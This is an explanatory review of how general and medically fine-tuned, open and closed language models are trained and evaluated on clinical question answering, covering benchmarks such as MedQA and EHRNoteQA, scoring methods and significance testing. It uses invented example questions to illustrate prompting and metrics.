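# Open and Closed Language Models on Clinical Question Answering: Does Medical Fine-Tuning Beat General Models?

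## What kinds of model and question are compared?

Clinical question answering is the use of computers to answer questions about medicine or about a particular patient. Most recent work on it uses large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They answer a question by continuing it. Some questions test general medical knowledge, such as which drug suits a given infection. Others concern one person's record, such as why a patient's creatinine rose on admission. A hospital or research group can choose from many models for either kind of question, and these models differ in who controls them and what text they were trained on.

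### Closed or open-weight, general or medical

A language model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model as a service, so every question, with any patient data in it, goes to a server outside the hospital unless the two sides arrange otherwise. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on local machines and train it further. People often call such models open-source, a little loosely, since their makers usually don't release the training data. In *EHRNoteQA*, Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested 27 models on questions about real hospital records. They ran the 24 open-weight models locally, but for the three OpenAI GPT models they had to use a Microsoft cloud platform that complies with US health privacy law.

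The other distinction concerns training. A general model has learned from a broad mixture of text and is meant for any purpose. A medical model has had extra training on biomedical or clinical material, by whatever method. Neither distinction settles the other, and all four combinations exist:

| | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) |
| **Open-weight** | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Meditron-70B (EPFL) |

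These four are well known but not new. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 both date from 2023, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since. The line between open and closed models is also not always clear. In their review of the field, *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) class the medical model GatorTronGPT as "semi-open".

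The "70B" in a name like Meditron-70B gives the number of weights, here 70 billion. Meditron-70B began as Llama-2-70B, a general open-weight model from Meta, which is therefore called its base model. Meditron-70B and GPT-4 differ in size, design, general training and medical training, so a gap in their performance reveals little about the effect of the medical training. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, criticize published comparisons for often having this problem, and they compare each medical model with its own base model instead.

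### How a model becomes medical

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the program processes a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Formally, the goal is to find the weights that maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The resulting program continues text well, and it has to learn many facts to do so.

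The most direct way to build a medical model is to pretrain it on biomedical text from the start. An early example is PubMedBERT, which was trained only on abstracts and full articles from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. It belongs to the BERT family, an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. GatorTronGPT, which has up to 20 billion weights, was also trained from scratch, on material that included 82 billion tokens of clinical text. This approach is expensive because developers must pay for all of the pretraining and cannot build on what a general model has already learned about ordinary language.

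Domain-adaptive pretraining avoids that expense. Developers take a finished general model and continue its pretraining on text from one field. According to *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), BioBERT started from the weights of the original BERT, which had learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and continued pretraining on PubMed. It kept BERT's vocabulary. Developers made Meditron the same way, using PubMed articles and clinical practice guidelines, and made BioMistral-7B by training the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct further on open-access PubMed articles. According to Jeong and colleagues, this practice became so common that a medical counterpart typically follows each release of a more capable general model.

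Pretraining of either kind produces a model that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well continue with another exam question. Post-training addresses this and has two main forms.

The first is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of a request followed by a good answer. The computation is almost the same as in pretraining, except that the model is usually trained to predict only the tokens of the answer. Medical models are trained on medical examples, but these can be of very different kinds. Asclepius-13B and qCammel-13 are both based on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, but Asclepius was trained on instructions about synthetic clinical notes and qCammel on synthetic conversations between patients and doctors.

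The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the model chose the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The model does not need written answers to copy, so it can learn ways of reasoning that were not in any examples.

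The last type of training is task fine-tuning, which uses labelled examples of the same task used to test the model. For example, the exam set MedQA has 10,178 training questions separate from its test questions, so a developer can train a model on one set and test it on the other. The training works the same way as instruction tuning, but the aim is to do well on one known kind of question rather than on medical requests in general.

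Models often combine these steps, and the names researchers give them sometimes obscure this. PMC-LLaMA had continued pretraining on biomedical text and then medical instruction tuning, so a good score for it cannot be credited to either step alone. Jeong and colleagues classified all ten of their medical language models as products of domain-adaptive pretraining. But for the three called Med42, the largest ingredients in the training mixture were mostly medical question sets, flashcards and conversations, and the question sets included MedQA. Med42 is better understood as a product of instruction tuning with substantial task fine-tuning, so any conclusion about medical pretraining that rests partly on Med42 also reflects the effects of those two steps.

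### Low-rank adapters

Training all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model takes a great deal of memory, and every trained version is another file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces both the memory and the storage needed. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. Training changes only B and A. B starts out as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, developers can merge BA into W₀, so the finished model runs no slower.

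*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8 (the rank is the narrow dimension of the two thin matrices). A full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, while the two thin ones together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues used an even lower rank and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut the file saved for each adapted version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

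LoRA is a training method that is not tied to any particular kind of training data. Jeong and colleagues use it for task fine-tuning, but it can also be used for instruction tuning or continued pretraining.

### Retrieval

A hospital can also supply a model with text instead of changing its weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component looks through a collection, such as clinical guidelines or journal articles, for passages relevant to the question and places them before the question in the prompt (the text that the model receives). Wang and colleagues find this attractive because readers can trace the evidence for an answer, which no longer rests only on what the model learned in training. Updating the collection gives the model new information without further training.

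Retrieval is easy to confuse with medical training because both add medical knowledge to a system. Retrieval adds it to the prompt when the model answers a question, and the model does not keep it afterward. It works with both closed and open-weight models, whether general or medical. It also changes what a test measures. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which presents a retrieval system, uses a set of research questions that normally come with the abstract of a relevant article, but withholds the abstract so that the system must also find suitable literature.

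### Zero-shot and few-shot prompting

Prompting, like retrieval, changes no weights. In zero-shot prompting the prompt holds an instruction and the question, and nothing more. Here is an invented example:

> Answer the question by choosing one of the options.
>
> Question: A 63-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate has fallen to 24 mL/min/1.73 m² and has stayed there for three months. What should her doctor do about the metformin?
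> (A) Continue the same dose
> (B) Increase the dose
> (C) Stop it
> (D) Give the whole daily dose in the morning
>
> Answer:

A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples in front of the same question. With two of them it looks like this:

> Answer the question by choosing one of the options.
>
> Question: Which blood test do doctors use to monitor the effect of warfarin?
> (A) International normalised ratio
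> (B) Platelet count
> (C) Serum albumin
> (D) Blood urea
>
> Answer: (A) International normalised ratio
>
> Question: Which of these is a recognised side effect of spironolactone?
> (A) Low potassium
> (B) High potassium
> (C) High sodium
> (D) Low uric acid
>
> Answer: (B) High potassium
>
> Question: A 63-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin. Her estimated glomerular filtration rate has fallen to 24 mL/min/1.73 m² and has stayed there for three months. What should her doctor do about the metformin?
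> (A) Continue the same dose
> (B) Increase the dose
> (C) Stop it
> (D) Give the whole daily dose in the morning
>
> Answer:

The right answer is (C) in both cases, because doctors should not give metformin when kidney function is this poor. The worked examples, which contain nothing about metformin or kidneys, mainly show the expected form of an answer. This helps most with models that have had little or no post-training.

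The label "zero-shot" can mislead, partly because researchers do not apply it uniformly. *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024), a study of 15 models on 22 question sets, calls its setting zero-shot but includes one worked example in multiple-choice prompts, because models then kept to the format better. The label also describes only the prompt, so a model tested zero-shot may have trained on questions from the same set. Med42's developers reported zero-shot results on exam sets whose training questions the model had seen in training, and Jeong and colleagues do not count those results as zero-shot for that reason.

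Few-shot prompts must also fit within a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. A single hospital note can fill the window of an older open-weight model, so Jeong and colleagues, who otherwise use three worked examples, had to leave five of their eight note-based sets out of the few-shot tests.

### The standard question sets

Most comparisons draw on the same few public datasets.

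| Dataset | What the model must do | Text supplied with the question | Usual test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Choose an answer to a US licensing-exam question | None | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Choose an answer to an Indian entrance-exam question | None | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Answer a research question with yes, no or maybe | An abstract without its conclusion | 500 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Choose an answer to a school, college or professional exam question | None | 1,089 or 1,871 |
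| MedNLI | Decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note | One sentence from a patient's note | 1,422 |
| EHRNoteQA | Answer a clinician's question about a patient | One to three discharge summaries | 962, or a part of them |

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from licensing exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. English-language comparisons use the US questions. Some ask for a single fact, but many describe a patient at length and then ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. In one, a young man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex; his urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. To reach the answer, *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a model must connect these findings with something it already knows about the infection.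 Jin, Pan and colleagues designed MedQA to test retrieval and supplied 18 medical textbooks to search. Later work mostly omits the textbooks, and the model answers from its weights.

MedMCQA comes from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, along with mock tests, and covers 21 subjects. Its questions average about 14 tokens in the portion that researchers use for testing, compared with about 117 for MedQA. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical tests, lists recall of facts, diagnosis, comparison of options and calculation among the abilities its questions test. Researchers report results on MedMCQA's development set of 4,183 questions because, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, the answers to the official test set of 6,150 are not public.

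*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from articles whose titles are questions. One such question is whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model gets the abstract without its conclusion. In this example, the abstract includes the result that 16% of the statin group developed the arrhythmia, compared with 33% of the others, so the model should answer yes. Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 such questions, half of which form the test set. A little over 55% of the labelled answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would be right more than half the time.

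MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a general test covering 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions each. Medical researchers pick the subjects they consider relevant, and their selections differ. Subramanian and colleagues use six subjects, with 1,089 questions in total. Jeong and colleagues add high school biology, nutrition and virology, for a total of 1,871. Two published scores on "medical MMLU" may therefore come from rather different tests.

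The note-based sets are harder to build, because patient records are confidential and only people with clinical training can write sensible questions about them. For MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, took sentences from the medical history section of real notes and asked clinicians to write three statements for each: one that must be true of the patient, one that might be and one that cannot be. The model has to sort the statements into these three categories. For example, one sentence reports raised ALT and AST, and the statement is that the patient has abnormal "lfts". To see that this must be true, a reader has to know that ALT and AST are liver enzymes and that "lfts" stands for liver function tests. A known flaw of MedNLI is that the clinicians' wording contains clues to the answer. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) confirms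 that a program that sees only the statement does better than one that always guesses the most common label.

EHRNoteQA comes closer to what a doctor might want from such a system. Kweon and colleagues had GPT-4 draft a question about each of 1,000 patients from their discharge summaries, the documents that sum up a hospital stay. Three clinicians then removed 38 questions and corrected many of the rest. Nearly two thirds of the remaining questions touch on treatment. Jeong and colleagues use only the patients with shorter records and set most of them aside for training and validation, leaving just 105 test questions. They also use four sets of questions about whether a note shows a given disease, and two about what an abbreviation means in context.

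The newer *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) covers 967 patients with up to five discharge summaries each. It contains a series of follow-up questions about each patient, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. Each answer is followed by a second question about which section of which note supports it. The set has 16,072 question-answer pairs in all.

### Why exams and notes test different abilities

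An exam question describes an invented patient in clean prose, with the relevant findings already picked out, and the candidate must supply a missing fact or chain of reasoning. When a question is about a real patient's record, all or nearly all of the answer is usually in the text. The model must find it among pages of abbreviations, misspellings and repeated test results, and notice when a later note contradicts an earlier one. Kweon and colleagues contrast the question of how to treat adenomyosis with the question of how a patient's medication changed between two admissions, which cannot be answered from medical knowledge alone.

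The two abilities overlap. MedNLI requires both knowledge and reading, as the liver example shows. PubMedQA relies more on reading than the other exam-style sets do, because its answer depends on an abstract in the prompt. Jeong and colleagues still group it with the medical knowledge questions, while Subramanian and colleagues put such questions in a separate category. The distinction between knowledge and reading matters especially for medical models because many of them were trained on PubMed, and journal articles differ from hospital notes in both form and language. Such training could improve a model's performance on exam questions without improving its performance on notes.

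Kweon and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how far scores on one kind of question carry over to the other. They had three clinicians grade the answers of 19 open-weight models to questions that other medical experts had written about discharge summaries, 100 questions per clinician. They compared each clinician's ranking of the models with the ranking on each dataset, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations for the three clinicians were 0.77, 0.81 and 0.80 on EHRNoteQA with free-text answers, and 0.59, 0.50 and 0.68 on MedQA. On PubMedQA, none exceeded 0.17. The clinicians' rankings correlated with one another at 0.85 or higher.

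The comparison somewhat favours EHRNoteQA, because its notes come from the same Boston hospital as those the clinicians used. The six medical subjects of MMLU, which are exam questions, reached 0.68, 0.65 and 0.80 for the three clinicians, and the third figure is as good as EHRNoteQA's. Still, choosing among those 19 models by MedQA score would have given a rough shortlist for reading notes, with a fair number of models in the wrong order.

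## How are answers scored, and when is a difference real?

Any ranking of models depends on how researchers score the output. They have to make decisions even for multiple-choice questions, because a language model writes text and may not name an option.

### Marking multiple-choice answers

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and compare it with the reference answer. Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match. Jeong and colleagues ignore capitalization, spaces and punctuation when comparing them. If the output matches more than one option, they mark it wrong even when one of the matches is correct, because otherwise a model could score by repeating the whole list of options.

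When replies are longer, researchers have to find the answer inside them. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a program first looks for set patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then reads the reply and picks out the letter. If it gives a letter, that letter replaces the program's result.

Constrained decoding makes this search unnecessary. Researchers allow only the option letters as the next token and take the most probable one. Suppose a model, given the metformin question above, assigns a probability of 0.60 to "The", 0.10 to "C", 0.04 to "B" and less to the other two letters. Without the constraint, it would probably start a sentence with "The", but under constrained decoding it answers (C) and is marked correct.

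Researchers can also do without a written answer and compare how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt. If they compare only the letters, the result is the same as constrained decoding to a single letter. If they compare the full text of the options, they add up the log probabilities of each option's tokens:

> score(a) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | prompt, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

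Every extra token lowers the sum, so scoring by the sum favours short options. If each word is one token, and a model gives each word of "Stop it" a probability of 0.2 and each word of "Give the whole daily dose in the morning" a probability of 0.5, the whole options have probabilities of 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004. "Stop it" is then about ten times as probable. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, but here that would make the longer option score higher, even though it is wrong. In *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), Christophe, Raha and colleagues, who developed Med42, score their clinical models by the full answer text.

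The scoring method can change which model scores higher. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that score the general test MMLU. LLaMA-65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, got 63.7% when it wrote the letter of its answer, 63.6% when the program compared the letters' probabilities, and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of full answers. Falcon-40B got 57.1%, 55.8% and 52.7%, so it beat LLaMA-65B on full answers but lost to it on letters. The programs also used slightly different prompt wording, but all three results are called MMLU scores.

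Written letters and letter probabilities agreed closely in that test, where each prompt included five worked examples. With chat models, they often disagree. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives two reasons. A reply such as "I believe the answer is A" doesn't begin with an option letter, and "A possible answer could be C" begins with the wrong one. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues told four chat models to reply with a single letter. Gemma-7B's most probable letter differed from its written answer on 56.8% of questions, and its MMLU accuracy was 30.2% when scored by probability and 50.8% when scored by written answer. For Mistral-7B, the mismatch was only 10.2% and the two scores were nearly equal. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a mismatch of over 60% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

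Results like these are a reason to score what the model writes, since that is what a user sees. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a widely used test suite that has moved to this method. Comparisons with closed models often have to use it because the makers of those models do not always reveal the probabilities, as Hugging Face points out.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

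Scoring written answers can understate a model's medical knowledge, because a reply that contains no valid answer loses the mark. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) ran five small models on an ordinary computer, allowed each reply ten tokens, and took the first valid answer in it. On PubMedQA, 99.0% of Meditron-7B's replies contained no "yes", "no" or "maybe". Hariprasad concludes that medical knowledge alone is not enough for structured question answering. That seems right, but the figure doesn't measure the model's medical knowledge. Meditron-7B has had no instruction tuning, and a model that starts by restating the question uses up its ten tokens before answering.

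Medical fine-tuning can cause formatting errors. According to *ClinFusion* (2026), general models fine-tuned on medical examples frequently break the requested format even when their medical knowledge is correct. The paper introduces a set of 900 samples that tests only format. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a version of the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that learned to answer medical questions with lists. It kept producing lists when the prompt asked for something else, and the graders could not extract an answer. *Medmarks* found formatting errors most often in smaller and medical models, and introduced a more forgiving grader for that reason. General models also make formatting errors. In *ABCD* (2026), most models satisfied the first extraction rule in over 95% of outputs, but two DeepSeek models did so in only 70–80%, mainly because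 of details such as missing spaces.

Strict marking can make medical models look less knowledgeable than they are, but it can also exaggerate their gains. Llama-2-70B has had no instruction tuning and may not give a usable reply to a zero-shot prompt. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may account for some of the apparent gains of two medical models built from it, which were trained partly on conversations.

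In the same study, the results depended partly on the scoring method. In zero-shot tests of medical knowledge with written answers, the medical model did significantly worse than its base model in 34.8% of comparisons and significantly better in 9.0%. With constrained decoding, these shares changed to 14.6% and 16.9%. Much of the apparent harm from medical training therefore came from answer format, but removing the format problem did not reveal a large benefit.

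Some unreadable replies, though, contain no correct answer, so a more lenient grader would still mark them wrong. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested models on extracting structured medication lists from the records of 200 patients. BioMistral-7B scored zero on every patient, while Mistral-7B scored 0.91 out of 1 with the best layout of the records. BioMistral's raw output was incoherent for 113 to 140 of the patients, depending on the layout, and for others the model had continued the prompt.

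Whether a format error should count depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital whose software has to read the output can't use a model that breaks the format, even if its answers are medically correct. But someone testing whether medical training added knowledge should count unreadable replies separately, as Hariprasad does.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Many clinical questions have no answer options. Older automatic measures compare the model's answer with an expert's reference answer, and most count the words the two share.

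- **Token F1** combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Researchers usually remove punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" first.
- **ROUGE-1**, which *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) uses for medical models, applies the same formula to all the words. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
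- **BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. It takes the share of the answer's runs of each length that also occur in the reference, and then the geometric mean of the four shares. If the answer has c words and the reference has r, and c is smaller, BLEU multiplies the result by e^(1 − r/c), so that very short answers don't score too well.

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should not take metformin while her kidney function is this low." One model gives the same sentence without "not". Another correctly writes "Stop metformin because her eGFR is below 30" (eGFR is the estimated filtration rate of the kidneys).

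| Measure | Same sentence without "not" | Correct answer in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0 |

The dangerous answer contains 12 of the reference's 13 words and adds none, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 1 and its recall is 12/13. BLEU falls further, to 0.77, because the missing word breaks up several runs of consecutive words. But none of these measures weights words by how much they matter to the meaning. BLEU would give the same score to a sentence that kept "not" and left out "kidney", even though that advice would still be sound.

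*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is designed to reward similar meaning as well as identical wording. A BERT-family model turns each token, read in context, into a list of numbers, and tokens used in similar ways get similar numbers. BERTScore matches each token in the answer with the most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches each reference token with the most similar answer token to get recall, and combines the two as in token F1. Its scores matched human judgments more closely than existing measures did on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems.

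This helps with synonyms, but a missing "not" is still only one token among many. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, cite several studies in which BERTScore and similar measures gave high scores to negated sentences. In their own example, the related measure BLEURT-20 gives 0.67 to a sentence that contradicts its reference. They trained a new version to detect negation, and it was about six times as sensitive to negation as BLEURT-20 on a set of deliberately damaged translations. It was still barely sensitive to replaced numbers, which in a clinical answer could include the dose.

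### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should and should not contain and assigns points to each item, so scoring doesn't require comparing wording. An invented rubric for the metformin question might give 6 points for advising the patient to stop the drug, 3 for naming kidney function as the reason and 1 for suggesting an alternative, and subtract 8 for advising the patient to continue. The score is the total points divided by the 10 positive points available. The reference sentence above would get 9/10, or −8/10 if "not" were removed.

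HealthBench is the best-known medical test of this kind. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Its 5,000 health conversations cover seven themes, and physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. The criteria fall on five axes, including accuracy, completeness and communication quality. A model can therefore score well overall but still handle emergencies badly, for example, or fail to ask for information it needs.

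Doctors are too slow and expensive to check every new model's answers against each criterion, so researchers mostly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge can work without a rubric for each question if it has a reference answer. One judge in *Medmarks* reads the question, the reference and the answer, then checks whether the answer makes the same core claim, includes all the necessary details, adds substantial claims, and contains anything clearly false or unsafe. Such a judge should detect a missing "not" and accept "stop" as equivalent to "should not take".

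When a language model grades the answers, the score depends partly on that judge. *Medmarks* found Gemini 3 Flash an excellent judge in general but far too lenient when it had to give a numerical score. It uses two judges on most of its open-ended tests to limit the bias of either one. For HealthBench, it replaced the usual judge, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, while *MeditronFO* (2026) reports scores assigned by Gemma-4-31B. HealthBench scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable. Researchers also have to check whether a judge agrees with physicians.

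Answer length also affects scores, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. All six medical models in *MeditronFO* scored higher on HealthBench than their base models, but part of the gain came from longer answers. After adjusting for length, the gain was still significant for four of the six. The medical models improved most in completeness, and four of them got worse at communication.

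### Is a two-point gap real?

Suppose that models A and B answer the same 500 questions, the size of PubMedQA's test set, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 330 | 45 |
| **A wrong** | 35 | 90 |

Model A scores 75% and model B scores 73% on the same 500 questions. Both were right or both were wrong on 420 of them, so the whole gap comes from the other 80. Only A was right on 45 of those, and only B was right on 35. If each question counts as +1 when only A was right, −1 when only B was right, and 0 otherwise, the average is (45 − 35)/500 = 0.02, or 2 points.

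Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how much the average typically varies between such sets, and here it is √((80/500 − 0.02²)/500) ≈ 0.018. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, here from about −1.5 to 5.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is a tie. The next table applies the same proportions to test sets of other sizes.

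| Questions | Test set of this size | 95% interval, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | EHRNoteQA, as Jeong and colleagues use it | −5.6 to 9.6 | Tie |
| 500 | PubMedQA | −1.5 to 5.5 | Tie |
| 1,273 | MedQA | −0.2 to 4.2 | Tie |
| 4,183 | MedMCQA | 0.8 to 3.2 | Win for A |

A tie therefore means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, but they may still differ. On 105 questions, A could be nearly ten points better and the result could still be a tie.

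The comparison has to be paired, using both models' results on each question. Treating the totals of 75% and 73% as results on two unrelated sets of 500 questions would give an interval of about −3.4 to 7.4 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Hariprasad uses, is also paired. Its simplest form gives (45 − 35)²/(45 + 35) = 1.25, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

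Jeong and colleagues calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which uses repeated sampling instead of the formula. A computer draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the gap between the two models on those questions, then repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the 10,000 gaps is the confidence interval. For the example above, this interval would be almost the same as the one from the formula.

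Either interval covers only the chance variation in which questions are in the test, not the effect of changing the prompt. A prompt that suits only one of two models can by itself create a gap between their scores. Hariprasad found that telling the small model Phi-3 Mini to answer as a practising physician lowered its MedQA accuracy by 21.5 points. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average on a set of science questions varied between 74% and 80% with different prompts and settings, although differences of that size were not significant on so small a set.

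### Wins, ties, losses and many comparisons

To summarize results across many models and datasets, Jeong and colleagues compare each medical model with its base model on each dataset. The medical model wins if the whole interval for the difference between them lies above zero, loses if it lies below, and ties otherwise. The win, tie and loss rates are the shares of comparisons with each result. On 13 sets of medical knowledge questions, with zero-shot prompts and written answers, Meditron-70B had no wins, eight ties and five losses against Llama-2-70B. With constrained decoding, it had four wins, six ties and three losses. Both models' weights were the same in the two tests, but the first result favors Llama-2-70B and the second slightly favors Meditron-70B.

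These rates ignore the size of the gaps and give every dataset the same weight. Nine of the 13 datasets are MMLU subjects with 100 to 310 questions each. With so few questions, only a large gap counts as a win or a loss, so a high tie rate is partly due to the small datasets.

*Medmarks* uses "win rate" differently, to mean the share of other models that a model outscores, averaged over datasets, with larger datasets counting somewhat more. Any higher raw score counts as a win, with no significance test, and the rate depends on which other models are in the pool.

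False wins and losses become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. If two models are equally good, a 95% interval for the difference between them will still exclude zero about one time in twenty. Over 13 independent comparisons between such models, the chance of at least one false win or loss is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, a strict standard that divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. The win on 4,183 questions in the example above would remain significant after a correction for 13 comparisons but not after one for 89.

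Jeong and colleagues base their zero-shot results on medical knowledge on 89 comparisons and do not correct for making so many. They point out that a correction would leave fewer significant differences. With written answers, the medical models had 8 wins, 50 ties and 31 losses. If medical training had made no difference, chance alone would have produced about two wins and two losses. A few of the eight wins may therefore be luck, but very few of the 31 losses can be.

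## Why was biomedical pretraining expected to help?

When developers began making medical versions of Llama and Mistral, extra training on biomedical text had usually improved earlier models' performance on biomedical tasks. Most of this evidence, gathered over several years, came from BERT-family models, which are hundreds of times smaller than Llama-2-70B.

The original BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, which seldom contain gene names like BRCA1 and use a very different mix of words from journal articles. PubMed's abstracts contain 4.5 billion words, and the full articles in its free archive, PubMed Central, contain another 13.5 billion. Developers could therefore train BERT on several times more biomedical text than the general text it had started with. Hospital notes differ from Wikipedia even more than journal articles do, and very few of them are public.

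### Gains in small encoders

BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers. A small extra layer, trained on labelled examples, uses those numbers to choose a label or mark a passage. BERT can't write an answer, so the early comparisons all involved fine-tuning both the general and the biomedical model on the task.

*BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon et al., 2019) continued BERT's pretraining on PubMed text. This raised the average F1 score by about 2.6 points over BERT on nine datasets that test finding the names of diseases, drugs, genes and species. On questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage, the gain over BERT was about 5 points on a measure that awards 1 if the model's first guess is right, 1/2 if its second is, and so on. The abstract reports a gain of 12.24 points on these questions, but that is over the best earlier systems, which BERT had already beaten by 7 points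 without biomedical pretraining.

Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, created the ClinicalBERT models by further training BERT and BioBERT on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, instead trained PubMedBERT from scratch on 14 million PubMed abstracts. They compared it with the earlier models on BLURB, a collection of 13 datasets built mostly from journal text.

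| Model | Biomedical text | MedNLI (notes) | BLURB average | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 77.6 | 76.1 | 51.6 | 70.4 |
| BioBERT | PubMed | 80.8 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 84.1 |
| ClinicalBERT, made from BioBERT | PubMed, then notes | 82.7 | 77.3 | 49.1 | 68.5 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed only | Not tested | 81.2 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The MedNLI figures come from Alsentzer and colleagues and the others from Gu and colleagues. ClinicalBERT did best on notes but little better than BERT on journal text, so the benefit depended on a close match between the extra pretraining text and the task. Even on notes, ClinicalBERT did no better than BioBERT at finding names and other identifying details, probably because MIMIC replaces such details with placeholders and the test records contained realistic invented ones.

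The evidence for question answering was weaker than the average scores suggest. Only two of BLURB's 13 datasets, PubMedQA and BioASQ, contain questions. Always answering yes on PubMedQA scores about 55%. BERT and ClinicalBERT scored lower than that, and PubMedBERT only matched it. BioASQ has just 140 test questions, all of them yes-or-no questions about research abstracts.

### Drug names in one piece

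PubMedBERT also had its own vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens into which a model splits its input. The program that builds the list starts from single characters and keeps joining them into longer pieces that are useful for writing the training text, until it has about 30,000. Words that are common in that text end up whole, and rare words have to be assembled from fragments. The fragments often have nothing to do with the meaning:

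| Term | BERT's vocabulary | PubMedBERT's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | diabetes | diabetes |
| hypertension | hyper, tension | hypertension |
| lymphoma | l, ym, ph, oma | lymphoma |
| naloxone | na, lo, xon, e | naloxone |
| acetyltransferase | ace, ty, lt, ran, sf, eras, e | acetyltransferase |

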